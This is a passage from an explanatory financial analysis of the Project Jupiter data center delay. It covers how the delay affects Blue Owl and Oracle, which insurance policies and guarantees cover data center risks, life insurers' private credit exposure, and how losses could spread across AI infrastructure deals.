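This account would reassure anyone with money in Blue Owl, and the source may have had a reason to give it, but the terms it describes are consistent with each other. Oracle is responsible for the power, so Blue Owl could normally ask for the higher rent from the planned date even if the finished buildings had no electricity. The notice lets Oracle argue that the permit and pipeline delays were outside its control, so the date of the increase should move too. If the source is right, the notice affects only when the higher rent begins, and Oracle keeps paying the lower rent until then.

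Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the Project Jupiter notice would free Oracle from any financial obligation. Many force majeure clauses exclude duties to pay money, and courts in New York, whose law governs many large US financings, tend to read the clauses narrowly. Blue Owl could also point out that Oracle chose to change the power plan during the permit process, and that more opposition was foreseeable because local people had been fighting the project since 2025. Oracle's best reply is that it could not have controlled the decisions of a land commissioner or a state supreme court. Its claim is probably stronger for the specific weeks or months of delay those decisions caused than for the project's lateness in general.

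### What happened after the notice

On October 8, Bloomberg reported that Oracle might get around the missing pipeline by trucking natural gas to the campus, at roughly four times the cost of pipeline gas. Oracle had already supplied a data center near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year.

Trucks could help the first part of the campus start up, but they are unlikely to supply all of it. If the full campus uses the pipeline's maximum of 400 million cubic feet a day, it would need 1,000 truck deliveries a day, assuming a large trailer carries 400,000 cubic feet of compressed gas. A first phase of 100 megawatts would need about 40 a day. The fuel cells would still need the air permit even if their gas came by truck.

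Connecting to the public grid would avoid the permit problem, at least for the data center's own site. Oracle told county commissioners that it would have to contract with a grid provider if the state refused the permit. According to Nexithon Technologies, the commission's chair replied that the county's bond agreements assumed on-site generation, so the change would have to come back to the commissioners. Switching to grid power could therefore reopen part of the financing.

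Work on the data center buildings continued through October. When Oracle gave a tour that month, crews were working near the cooling equipment, but the developers had not started building the microgrid because they were still waiting for the permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). A few days later, Oracle announced that it had awarded more than $994 million in contracts in New Mexico (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). Oracle's actions did not suggest that it wanted to leave, and the lease reportedly did not allow it to.

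The state scheduled the permit hearing for December 7 in nearby Sunland Park, according to *Data center Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for early December* (Bowling, 2026). That was two weeks after the state's deadline for deciding on the permit, so one of the dates would almost certainly have had to change.

In early November, after revising its application again, Yucca Growth Infrastructure waived the November 23 deadline and joined the state's environment department in asking to postpone the hearing, according to Willis (2026), in *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*.

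The request makes a late opening more likely, since construction of the microgrid can't start until the state issues the permit. It may also weaken Oracle's force majeure claim, because this postponement followed a change that the project's own side made to its application, whereas Oracle didn't choose the court's halt in August. Oracle could answer that the state's requirements left no real choice, but that dispute could easily last longer than the delay.

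### What a year's delay costs Blue Owl

Under the terms Reuters' source described, Blue Owl's $3 billion of equity earns 9 percent, or $270 million a year, during development and 11 percent, or $330 million a year, after completion. A simple estimate of Blue Owl's loss from a one-year delay is therefore $60 million, the difference between the two annual returns.

That estimate leaves out the fact that the higher payments will still last as long as originally planned. Blue Owl therefore gets all of them a year later, plus an extra $270 million. The delay increases the total it receives, but whether it is better or worse off depends on how heavily it discounts later payments. A present value calculation accounts for this by reducing each future payment according to how far away it is.

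Let V be the value, on the planned opening date, of everything Blue Owl would receive if the campus opened on time, and let r be the yearly discount rate. With payments at the end of each year, a one-year delay gives Blue Owl $270 million after a year and something worth V at that same point. In millions of dollars:

cost of delay = V − (270 + V) ÷ (1 + r) = (r × V − 270) ÷ (1 + r)

The delay costs Blue Owl money only if the discount rate (r) multiplied by the value of the finished investment (V) is more than $270 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent, V would have to be more than $2.7 billion.

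To put a number on V, assume that the higher payments last fifteen years, the shortest term in Oracle's future leases, and that Blue Owl's stake is still worth $3 billion at the end. At 10 percent, the fifteen payments of $330 million are worth $2.51 billion on the planned opening date and the final $3 billion is worth $0.72 billion. V is then about $3.23 billion, and the cost of delay is:

(0.10 × 3,228 − 270) ÷ 1.10 ≈ $48 million

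That is 1.6 percent of the equity. A nineteen-year term would change it only slightly, to about $50 million. The final value and the discount rate matter more:

| Value of Blue Owl's stake when the lease ends | 8% discount rate | 10% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gain of $41 million | Gain of $17 million | About zero |
| $1.5 billion | Gain of $6 million | Loss of $15 million | Loss of $29 million |
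| $3 billion | Loss of $29 million | Loss of $48 million | Loss of $58 million |

Blue Owl can gain from a delay if the building will be worth little when the lease ends, because the delay gives it an extra year of income from an asset with a limited life. If the building will hold its value, waiting another year for it costs Blue Owl more. Nobody knows what a data center designed in 2026 will be worth in the 2040s, so the top row isn't absurd.

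All of these figures are small beside $3 billion because Oracle keeps paying. If Blue Owl received nothing during the extra year, its loss in the $3 billion, 10 percent case would be $293 million instead of $48 million. The loss would be far larger if Oracle also stopped covering the debt costs. A year's interest on the full loan, at the 6.5 percent assumed earlier, is $1.17 billion, or 39 percent of Blue Owl's equity.

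The calculation also assumes that the delay doesn't raise construction costs or make refinancing harder. If the campus opened a year late, at the end of 2029, the owners would probably need to extend the construction loan, and they would be seeking long-term lenders after a very public delay. A higher interest rate on the new debt could cost Blue Owl more than the late rent does, unless Oracle has to cover the extra interest as well.

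### What it costs Oracle

During a year of delay, Oracle would pay Blue Owl $270 million and cover the debt costs. If the project company had drawn the whole loan, the two would total about $1.44 billion, or $120 million a month, for a campus earning no revenue. Oracle has enough cash for this, but it already spends more on construction and equipment than its business brings in.

The notice's savings in that year depend on what the higher rent includes. If debt costs stay the same after completion, Oracle postpones only the $60 million difference in Blue Owl's return. If the higher rent also has to repay $18 billion of debt over fifteen years at 7 percent, as in the earlier refinancing example, it would be about $2.31 billion a year, and Oracle would postpone roughly $870 million. In either case, Oracle still owes the higher rent for the full term afterward. On the source's account, a year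 of delay therefore adds $1.44 billion to Oracle's total payments.

The revenue is much larger. Oracle's price for the New Mexico capacity isn't public, but its wider agreement with OpenAI gives a rough guide. In 2025 the companies agreed on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in a contract reportedly worth about $300 billion over five years. That is around $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or more than $30 billion a year for 2.45 gigawatts. The real figure could be quite different, because capacity comes into use gradually and companies measure gigawatts in different ways.

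Most of that revenue would be delayed, not lost, if OpenAI still wanted the capacity and Oracle's contract allowed late delivery. Oracle would also avoid some running costs. Any chips it had already bought would lose value quickly as newer models came out, but Oracle could reduce that loss by sending them to other sites, if those had spare power.

Investors seem to have seen the risk the same way. KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader said they were concerned that Oracle might have to wait longer to record some of the revenue it has under contract, according to Wheatley. He called Oracle's cash position the "most tenuous" of the major cloud companies and said such delays would affect Oracle more than its richer competitors.

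It is unclear from the source what would happen if the delay lasted several years. Oracle can't end the lease, so it might have to keep paying the lower rent and the debt costs, about $1.44 billion a year, indefinitely. But contracts of this kind often set a final date after which the parties' rights change, and Oracle could also argue that a campus without a permit is not what it agreed to rent. As long as Oracle keeps paying, Blue Owl and the banks can wait out a long delay fairly comfortably. If Oracle won the right to stop paying, the project company would have to cover the interest from Blue Owl's equity or another source of protection, such as insurance.

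## What insurance and guarantees cover, and who pays

Insurers are exposed to data center deals through the policies they sell and the project debt they own. Life insurers often own such debt because they need long-term investments for premiums they collect decades before they pay most claims.

Hoffman's summary seems to refer mainly to insurance policies, because it mentions insurers separately from "financial backers", which would include an insurer holding a project's bonds. Semafor had also published an article about the policies that morning, *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026), which described skeptical insurers as developers' latest headache. Hoffman may still have meant both, since a life insurer with $500 million of a project's bonds is both a backer and an insurer.

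### How a policy moves a loss

Suppose a tenant owes a project company 100 in rent, and the project company owes its lenders 86. If the tenant pays in full, the company's owners keep 14. If the tenant pays only 60, all of it goes to the lenders, who are still short by 26, and the owners get nothing.

If the lenders have a policy that pays 20 for this kind of default, their loss falls from 26 to 6, unless the policy excludes the cause of the default.

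| Who loses | No policy | Policy pays 20 | Policy excludes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Lenders | 26 | 6 | 26 |
| Insurer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The total loss is always 40, but insurance changes who bears it, depending on the wording of the policy. A dispute over that wording can take years, and the lenders may have to do without the 20 in the meantime.

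### Damage during construction

Construction all-risks insurance, often called builder's risk in the United States, pays to repair or replace physical damage to a building before it is finished, typically from fire, storms, theft or leaks. Exclusions usually include war, nuclear accidents, wear, and the cost of correcting bad design or workmanship, but many policies pay for the damage that a defect causes elsewhere. If a badly installed pipe bursts above a server hall, the insurer might pay for the ruined servers but not for the pipe.

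These policies have become very large. Zurich, a Swiss insurer, told Bloomberg that the average data center project in its portfolio was worth $150 million five years ago and is worth $3 billion now, according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026). S&P Global Ratings, in *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks*, expects construction alone at some of the biggest sites to have an insurable value of $10 billion to $30 billion. A single large insurer will cover at most a few billion dollars of that, so brokers assemble groups of insurers to share the risk of one site. One such program, from the broker Aon, offers up to $5 billion of cover for construction damage, delay, and damage and lost income after opening, according to Tarre's *Aon expands data centre insurance cover to USD $5 billion* (July 2026).

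People in the industry disagree about whether there is enough insurance for the largest campuses. Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's head of construction and surety, says there isn't. She told Bloomberg that projects are under growing pressure to buy "full limits", meaning cover for the whole value of the site. Claims Journal links this pressure to the growing role of private credit, or lending by investment funds and similar firms instead of banks. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* that up to half the value of a very large campus is uninsured.

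The broker Willis takes nearly the opposite view, saying the insurance market can provide up to $15 billion in coverage for a large data center and that many operators buy more than they need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance*.

Much of this disagreement is probably about how bad an event to insure against. If a $20 billion campus had four equally valuable buildings, far enough apart that a fire would destroy only one, a $5 billion policy would cover the worst plausible fire, and Willis could reasonably call anything more a waste. But a tornado could hit all four buildings, and a lender that insists on full cover would want $20 billion, which is more than Willis says the market can offer. Project Jupiter's known loans and equity total $21 billion, so it would have the same problem if its lenders wanted full cover, but their requirements aren't public.

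Kinzer expects insurers to start passing some of this risk to investors through securities similar to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a premium unless a specified disaster happens. Those investors would take on the risk of a fire or storm, but not the risk that the finished data center loses money.

### Why a missing permit is not normally a claim

Insurers usually add delay cover, which they call delay in start-up insurance, to the construction policy. It pays for interest and lost income, typically after a waiting period of one to three months and up to an agreed maximum.

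If a fire delays a data center's opening by 180 days and the policy has a 60-day waiting period, the insurer pays 120 days of loan interest. At the $3.2 million a day estimated earlier for Project Jupiter, that is about $385 million. The project company has to pay the other $192 million itself.

If a missing permit causes the same 180-day delay, the insurer normally pays nothing. Siddhartha Jha, chief executive of the insurer Arbol, told Liu (2026) in *Insurer Rolls Out Policy to Protect Data Centers Against Growing Backlash* that standard policies require physical damage for a claim. Jha was promoting a product that fills this gap, but the requirement is well established. It would normally also rule out claims for a late pipeline, a transformer shortage or a slow grid connection. Some insurers will extend the cover to a supplier's factory, but they still require physical damage there.

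The reported causes of delay at Project Jupiter, the air permit and the gas pipeline, involve no damage, so its project company probably couldn't claim on delay cover, if it has any.

On October 20, 2026, Arbol launched a product for developers and lenders that covers government moratoriums on construction. It pays a predetermined sum if the moratorium is still in force after an agreed waiting period, so nobody has to prove damage or calculate a loss. Potential demand is large. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 106 projects, representing about $198 billion of investment, in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition.

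Jha said that companies with tens of billions of dollars of construction had lined up to buy the policy. That figure is the value of the buildings, and the amount insured could be much smaller. Robert Hartwig, an insurance expert at the University of South Carolina, told Liu that the policy could calm investors but would be "difficult to roll out rapidly" because each location has different risks.

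Even this policy might not have helped at Project Jupiter. An insurer could argue that the court's 25-day pause in the permit process was not a halt to construction, or that it was too short. Developers also usually can't buy cover for a dispute that has already started.

The damage requirement still applies once a data center is operating. Business interruption insurance replaces income lost during an outage, but outages without damage rarely trigger damage-based policies, according to *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026). S&P Global Ratings expects the big cloud companies to keep covering much of this risk through captives, which are insurers they own. The corporate group that suffered the outage then pays the claim itself, unless the captive has bought its own insurance.

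### Contractors that fail to build and borrowers that fail to pay

A performance bond protects a project's owner if the contractor doesn't finish the job. The company that issues it, called a surety, is often an insurer. If the owner declares the contractor in default, the surety can pay for the work to continue, bring in another contractor, or pay the owner up to the amount of the bond.

Suppose a contractor goes bankrupt before receiving the last $1 billion of its contract price, and a replacement charges $1.3 billion to finish the job. The owner still has the $1 billion it would have paid the first contractor, so the surety owes the other $300 million, if the bond is large enough.

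The surety can refuse to pay if the owner caused the default by not paying the contractor, or made major changes to the contract without the surety's consent. It doesn't cover delays that are not the contractor's fault, such as delays caused by a missing permit. Unlike most insurers, a surety can demand its money back from the contractor, so it loses money mainly when the contractor is bankrupt. Companies rarely publish the bonds on private data centers, and recent examples that state an amount are hard to find.

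Credit insurance, which banks buy on their own loans, has a much broader trigger. The insurer pays a share of the bank's loss if the borrower misses a payment and still hasn't paid after a waiting period, often several months. The reason for the missed payment usually doesn't matter.

The common exclusions concern the bank's own conduct, such as defective loan documents or major changes to the loan without the insurer's consent. A bank that wants to give a late project another year to repay may therefore have to ask its insurer first.

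Barclays has been seeking this kind of cover on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026), a Bloomberg story. It wants insurers to take more than half of the credit risk on some of the loans. Insurers covering half of $10 billion would owe the full $5 billion only if every borrower defaulted and Barclays recovered nothing. The talks were still exploratory in late October.

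Barclays wants the insurance partly so that it can lend more. Regulators require banks to hold capital against possible losses. A bank that passes on some of the risk, through insurance or by selling it to investors, can use the freed capital for new loans. Credit insurance can therefore increase total AI debt while reducing the bank's share of the risk on each loan.

Credit insurers may not have room for much more data center risk. In a Willis survey released in May, several said they were "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure". This limit is separate from the one on construction cover, so a bank could struggle to insure a loan against default even if unlimited fire insurance were available.

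Assuming typical wording, the policies would respond to four different problems like this:

| | Fire delays the opening | Permit arrives late | Contractor goes bankrupt | Tenant stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction damage cover | Pays for repairs | No | No | No |
| Delay cover | Pays after the waiting period | No | No | No |
| Moratorium cover | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Performance bond | Usually not | No | Yes | No |
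| Credit insurance | If the borrower misses a payment | If the borrower misses a payment | If the borrower misses a payment | If the borrower misses a payment |

The credit insurance row best supports Hoffman's claim about insurers. A late permit doesn't trigger delay cover, but if the delay leaves the project company unable to pay its interest, the banks can claim on their credit policies. The loss would reach an insurer several steps later, probably not the one that covered the building.

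### What a building or chip will be worth later

Residual value insurance pays if an asset is worth less than an insured sum on a set date, such as the end of a lease. The owner usually has to sell the asset or have it appraised first. Insurers typically exclude loss of value caused by damage or poor maintenance. Companies have long used this cover for aircraft and vehicles, which have active secondhand markets. AI chips and the buildings designed for them have a shorter track record, so an insurer would find it hard to price the cover.

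The large public examples for data centers are guarantees from technology companies. The best known is Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, a campus under construction in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture behind it, and funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent. The venture's financing vehicle, Beignet, raised roughly $27 billion of debt, about 90 percent of the project's value, according to Schmedders (2026) in the Fortune commentary *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. That implies a total value of about $30 billion.

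Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it has the option to leave every four years. Lenders would not normally finance a building for two decades based on a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the campus goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than an agreed minimum.

Suppose the venture still owes 24 when Meta leaves, the floor is also 24, and the campus sells for 15. Meta pays the 9 difference, and the lenders get all their money back. But when Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said the payment was capped and the guarantee covered the first sixteen years of operation. If the cap in this example were 6, the lenders would lose 3.

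This arrangement gives Meta flexibility and probably a smaller liability on its balance sheet, because a four-year lease commits it to far less rent than a twenty-year one. The lenders get a promise that is likely to matter most if demand for computing falls, because Meta would then be most likely to leave and a buyer would pay least for the campus.

The lenders have little protection besides Meta's promise. Schmedders cites a paper in which Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments due. If that cash fell by more than about 11 percent, it would no longer cover the payments. The debt is therefore about as safe as Meta is. S&P seems to agree, since it changed its outlook on Hyperion's debt to negative when it did the same for Meta.

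For chips, the closest equivalent is a promise from Nvidia to CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows heavily to buy Nvidia's products. Nvidia said that until 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. This protects CoreWeave's income, which helps its lenders, but it doesn't set a minimum price for the chips.

### Google's backing of leases for Anthropic

A lease guarantee pays if the tenant doesn't, so it is a close substitute for credit insurance. In December 2025, the developer Hut 8 announced a 15-year, $7 billion lease at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. The tenant is Fluidstack, a young cloud company that will provide the computing to Anthropic. Hut 8's lenders might have hesitated to rely on Fluidstack for 15 years of rent, but Google agreed to guarantee the payments for the whole term.

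Google's guarantee covers only rent that Fluidstack owes. If Hut 8 delivered the building late and the lease therefore postponed the rent, Google would owe nothing in the meantime. The lenders would then depend on Hut 8's equity and its contracts with builders.

Technology companies and insurers take these risks for different reasons. An insurer charges a premium and tries to spread its exposure over many unrelated customers. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so it benefits if the data center opens. Google can also ask for something other than a premium. In 2025, it received rights to buy shares in another developer, TeraWulf, when it backed about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to that company.

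Google's risk is therefore more concentrated than an insurer's would be. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could have to pay the rent while its investment in Anthropic lost value and its chip sales fell. Google can afford a $7 billion lease, and its guarantee probably protects Hut 8's lenders better than an insurance policy full of exclusions would. A guarantee from a company with less cash or many more such commitments would be less reassuring.

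### Life insurers as owners of the debt

An insurer that owns a project's bonds has no policy exclusions to protect it. If the project company doesn't pay, the insurer loses money like any other lender, whether the cause was a fire, a permit problem or a bankrupt tenant.

Private equity firms, which buy companies using their clients' money and borrowed funds, now own many of the life insurers that make such investments. Privately owned insurers' share of US life industry assets rose from 2.5 percent to nearly 20 percent in 14 years (Recamara, 2026, *Privately-owned insurers now hold nearly 20% of US life industry assets*). Many of the buyers also run private credit businesses, so they can use the insurers' money to fund their own loans.

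Granato and Drall (2026) argue in *Private Credit's State Backstop* that owning an insurer lets a private equity firm keep the profits and pass much of the risk to others. The firm earns fees for managing the insurer's investments and keeps what those investments earn beyond what the insurer has promised its policyholders. If the investments fail and the insurer becomes insolvent, state guaranty funds protect the policyholders. The funds raise the money afterward by charging the surviving insurers based on the premiums they collect, regardless of how much risk they took, so a cautious insurer can end up paying for a reckless competitor's failure.

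In most states, surviving insurers can then subtract those charges from their state taxes. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, puts the number at 44 states. He says private credit firms have made many of the loans behind AI data centers and warns that taxpayers could pay if those loans default together. He also cites Granato and Drall's finding that insurers owned by private equity firms put 49.5 percent of their new investment in 2024 into privately placed instruments, compared with around 14 percent for unaffiliated life insurers. Granato and Drall estimate that default rates above 15 percent on private credit could make insurers insolvent.

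A default rate is higher than a loss rate because lenders usually recover some of their money. If they recovered 60 cents on the dollar, a 15 percent default rate would mean a 6 percent loss rate.

KBRA, a credit rating agency, replied in August with *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* (2026), which says that owning private credit doesn't mean an insurer is close to insolvency, and that Granato and Drall's conclusion depends on a long chain of inferences. It describes guaranty funds as a last resort paid for mainly by the industry, "not through taxpayer appropriations". KBRA has an interest in the dispute because it earns money by rating this kind of debt, but it is right that several things have to go wrong before a guaranty fund pays. The funds protect policyholders, not the lenders to a data center. They also normally limit what each policyholder can recover, so Dayen overstates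 their coverage when he writes that they cover all of an insolvent insurer's liabilities.

The two sides are partly describing different stages of payment. Insurers pay the charge first, as KBRA says, and the state gives up tax revenue later. If a state returned the whole charge in five equal yearly tax credits, and the insurer discounted later payments at 5 percent a year, the credits would be worth about 87 percent of the charge. Granato and Drall have the stronger argument about who ultimately pays, because taxpayers in such a state would bear most of the cost even though its government made no direct payment.

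The evidence on whether life insurers are in danger is more favorable to the industry. *Private credit: what the data actually show*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, finds that private credit made up roughly 6 percent of life insurers' general-account assets in 2025, and that insurers with more of it looked financially stronger. The life insurers' trade body, ACLI (2026), says such investments pose no fundamental risk to policyholders or the financial system.

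The finding about strength is less reassuring than it sounds, because stronger insurers may be more willing to buy complicated debt, and an insurer's reported strength depends partly on the valuations and ratings that critics distrust. The 6 percent average is also a poor guide to the insurers with the most private credit. Definitions of private credit vary widely too. State regulators are examining $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit. If that were 6 percent of the insurers' total assets, they would have $20 trillion, far more than the US life industry has.

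None of these figures separates data center debt from other private credit, so they can't show how concentrated it is. Concentration would make a big difference to how much capital an insurer could lose. For example, if an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital held $5 billion of data center debt and lost 30 percent of it, the $1.5 billion loss would use up about a fifth of its capital. If it held $20 billion of the same debt, it would lose $6 billion, or three quarters of its capital.

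In June, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, was scrutinizing the credit risk of insurers' data center investments, according to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026). On September 25, the day after Hoffman's piece, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported new checks on ratings, valuations and the use of offshore reinsurance, which moves an insurer's obligations to a company abroad. Ratings help determine how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. If regulators decided that data center bonds deserved lower ratings, life insurers would have to hold more capital or buy fewer of those bonds, even if every project were still paying on time.

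## The argument that one failure can spread

Hoffman's one-sentence summary compresses a longer argument. A warning about the whole market, and not just one unlucky project, needs four premises:

1. The parts of a deal depend on one another.
2. At least one part is likely to fail.
3. The loss gets past the owners and reaches lenders and insurers.
4. Other deals share the same exposures, so the trouble reaches them too.

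Hoffman states only the first and third of these premises, though "start to wobble" in the headline suggests the second. All four have to hold for the market-wide warning to be right. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the warning would have about a 41 percent chance of being right.

### The parts of a deal depend on one another

This is the easiest premise to accept. At Project Jupiter, the banks lent because Oracle had signed a lease, Oracle's revenue from the site depends on electricity, and the electricity depends on an air permit. The owners' plan to repay the banks depends on all of these.

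But a deal can survive some failures if there are other ways to get what it needs. Oracle might bring gas to the campus by pipeline or by truck, and the Michigan project lost one equity investor and found others. Lenders can also waive a missed condition, and they usually have good reason to if enforcing it would leave them owning a half-built data center.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the thing it replaces. Suppose the pipeline and the trucks each had a 20 percent chance of being unavailable. If those risks were unrelated, the chance that the campus had no gas would be only 4 percent. But the fuel cells can't run without an air permit, however the gas arrives. If the permit also had a 20 percent chance of failing, the chance that the fuel cells produced no power would be about 23 percent.

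Guarantees have a similar weakness. Chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies pledge as collateral, and often own shares in those companies too, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the US Federal Reserve's November financial stability report. If demand for AI fell, the borrower's income, the value of the chips and the guarantor's sales would fall together. A guarantee from a company as rich as Nvidia still helps lenders, but they shouldn't count it as independent protection.

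### At least one part is likely to fail

Suppose a project needs ten things to go right during construction, such as the permit, the power supply, the chip deliveries and the contractor's work. Each has a 3 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. Then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26 percent

The 3 percent is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If each risk is 1 percent, the result is about 10 percent, and if each is 5 percent, it is 40 percent. For permits and power, 3 percent is probably too low, since local opposition alone blocked or delayed at least 106 projects in the first half of 2026.

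Across ten such projects with the original 3 percent risks, the chance of at least one failure is about 95 percent. Journalists would nearly always have a troubled data center to write about, even if developers had planned every project carefully, so a single notice like Oracle's is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

The calculation changes when failures share a cause. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one event, such as the loss of the power supply, makes all ten conditions fail. Each condition also has about a 1 percent chance of failing separately, so its total chance of failing is still 3 percent.

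| | Independent failures | Partly shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one condition fails | 26% | 12% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.3% | 2% |
| Average number of failures | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The shared cause makes a trouble-free project more likely, but it also makes a cluster of failures about seven times as likely. That leaves lenders worse off, because a deal can usually survive one late permit but might not survive a late permit, an overspent budget and a downgraded tenant in the same year.

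Within a project, a lack of electricity can cause several failures at once. The builders can't fully test the equipment, the tenant can't use the building, and the owners will struggle to refinance. Across projects, the shared cause could be disappointing revenue from AI. The expected earnings of cloud companies, model developers, chipmakers, makers of cooling equipment and data center operators all depend on the future of AI, according to the Bank of England's *All chips in!*, which puts AI stocks at roughly 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500.

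Most failures during construction, though, would be delays or cost overruns rather than collapses. If a deal's protections absorbed nine in ten of them, the 26 percent chance of failure would become a 2.6 percent chance of a loss to lenders.

### How much of the loss reaches lenders and insurers

The tenant's lease is the strongest protection. If, as Reuters' source said, Oracle can't end the Jupiter lease and has to cover the debt costs, a delay costs Oracle a lot and the banks very little.

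In November, the European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that eight technology companies, including Oracle, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of such commitments outside their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. These commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

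Commentators usually present these totals as a danger, which they are for the companies' own shareholders and bondholders. But the leases and guarantees included in them protect a project's lenders. A lease does this by moving losses from the banks to the tenant, which works as long as the tenant can afford all its commitments at once.

Equity absorbs a fall in the project's value, but it may not help with a shortage of cash. By the time a project is in trouble, most of the owners' money has usually been spent on land, buildings and equipment, so it isn't available to pay interest. A project company can therefore be worth more than it owes and still miss a payment. Lenders often require a reserve account to cover some months of interest, but a delay of a year or more could easily exhaust it.

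A force majeure delay usually postpones rent without canceling it, which also limits the loss. But the loan's due date doesn't automatically move with the rent. If the rent starts a year late and the lenders won't extend the loan, the owners have one less year to show that the building works before they refinance.

Some loans already last longer than the customer contracts that provide the income to repay them. Schmedders cites one CoreWeave loan that runs about 24 months longer than the average contract supporting it. Suppose a seven-year loan at 9 percent interest is repaid in equal yearly amounts and supported by a five-year contract. When the contract ends, the borrower still owes about 35 percent of the original loan. It can probably repay the rest if the customer renews, but the lenders are relying on a renewal that the customer hasn't agreed to.

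Postponing rent can also help some creditors and hurt others. Peck saw a tenant's power to do so as reassuring for bond investors, but that reassurance applies to people who lend to the tenant. She quoted Johnathan Owen on this point. He is a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management who covers investment-grade debt, which includes Oracle's bonds.

Postponing rent deprives the project's lenders of cash, and they benefit only if it makes Oracle less likely to default later. On an $18 billion loan at 6.5 percent, a year without interest would cost them $1.17 billion. If an Oracle default would cost them 40 percent of the loan, the postponement would have to reduce the chance of default by about 16 percentage points for them to break even, which postponing rent on one lease is very unlikely to do.

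The conflict seems mild at Jupiter because Oracle reportedly keeps covering the debt costs. At a site where the tenant can postpone everything, that ability comforts the tenant's bondholders but should worry the project's lenders.

Policy exclusions would usually protect insurers from the late permit itself, but not from a default on debt they owned or had insured. Outsiders often can't tell which insurers are exposed. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that increasingly complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

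The argument is weak when a project is delayed but its tenant can pay, because the tenant and the owners would probably bear most of the cost. It is much stronger when the tenant can't pay. The rent, the refinancing and most of the building's value depend on the tenant, so the lenders would lose several protections at once.

### One customer behind many leases

Trouble can reach other deals through a tenant or customer they share, a lender they share, or the market price of similar debt.

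OpenAI is probably the most important shared customer. It is the reason for both the New Mexico and Michigan sites, and Nvidia has promised to back OpenAI's lease at another very large data center. OpenAI also accounted for almost half of the future revenue Oracle had under contract in May, and its agreement with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the technology writer Ed Zitron's argument that Oracle's existence "hinges on whether OpenAI can make good" on this agreement. That is probably too strong, because Oracle also has an established software business, but Oracle would find its leases much harder to afford without OpenAI.

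OpenAI's ability to pay depends partly on investors. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated that companies making AI models and applications have an operating margin of minus 59 percent, while chip and equipment makers have a margin of 41 percent. Rogelberg quotes him saying that the AI boom's profits are "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". If he is right, a bad year for fundraising could hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and landlords at the same time.

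A shared customer also makes a lender less diversified than it looks. Suppose a bank lends to ten projects, each with a 3 percent chance of losing its tenant. If the tenants are unrelated, the chance that three or more projects lose theirs is about 0.3 percent. If all ten projects share one tenant, there is a 3 percent chance that they all lose it. The bank's average loss is the same in both cases, but sharing a tenant makes it much more likely that the bank loses its whole portfolio at once.

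Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, provided a method for calculating who gets paid when companies owe money to one another. Each company pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor, and its owners get nothing:

payment = the smaller of (what the company owes) and (its own cash + what others pay it)

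Each company's payment depends on what the others pay, so the method solves for all the payments together. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

Suppose an AI company owes its tenant 60. The tenant has 10 of its own cash and owes 35 in rent, 20 to Project A and 15 to Project B. Project A owes its lenders 16 and Project B owes its lenders 12. Neither project company has any other cash.

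| | AI company pays 60 | AI company pays 30 | AI company pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's shareholders keep | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Projects' owners keep | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Projects' lenders receive | 28 | 28 | 20 |

If the AI company pays only half of what it owes, the tenant absorbs the entire loss and both projects still receive their full rent. If it pays 10, the tenant has only 20 to cover rent of 35. Project A gets 11.4 and Project B gets 8.6, so both default, although they have no contract with each other.

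In the last column, the AI company pays 50 less than it owes, and everyone else's losses add up to 50. The chain distributes the loss without increasing it. Legal costs, forced sales and frightened lenders can increase it, but this model leaves them out.

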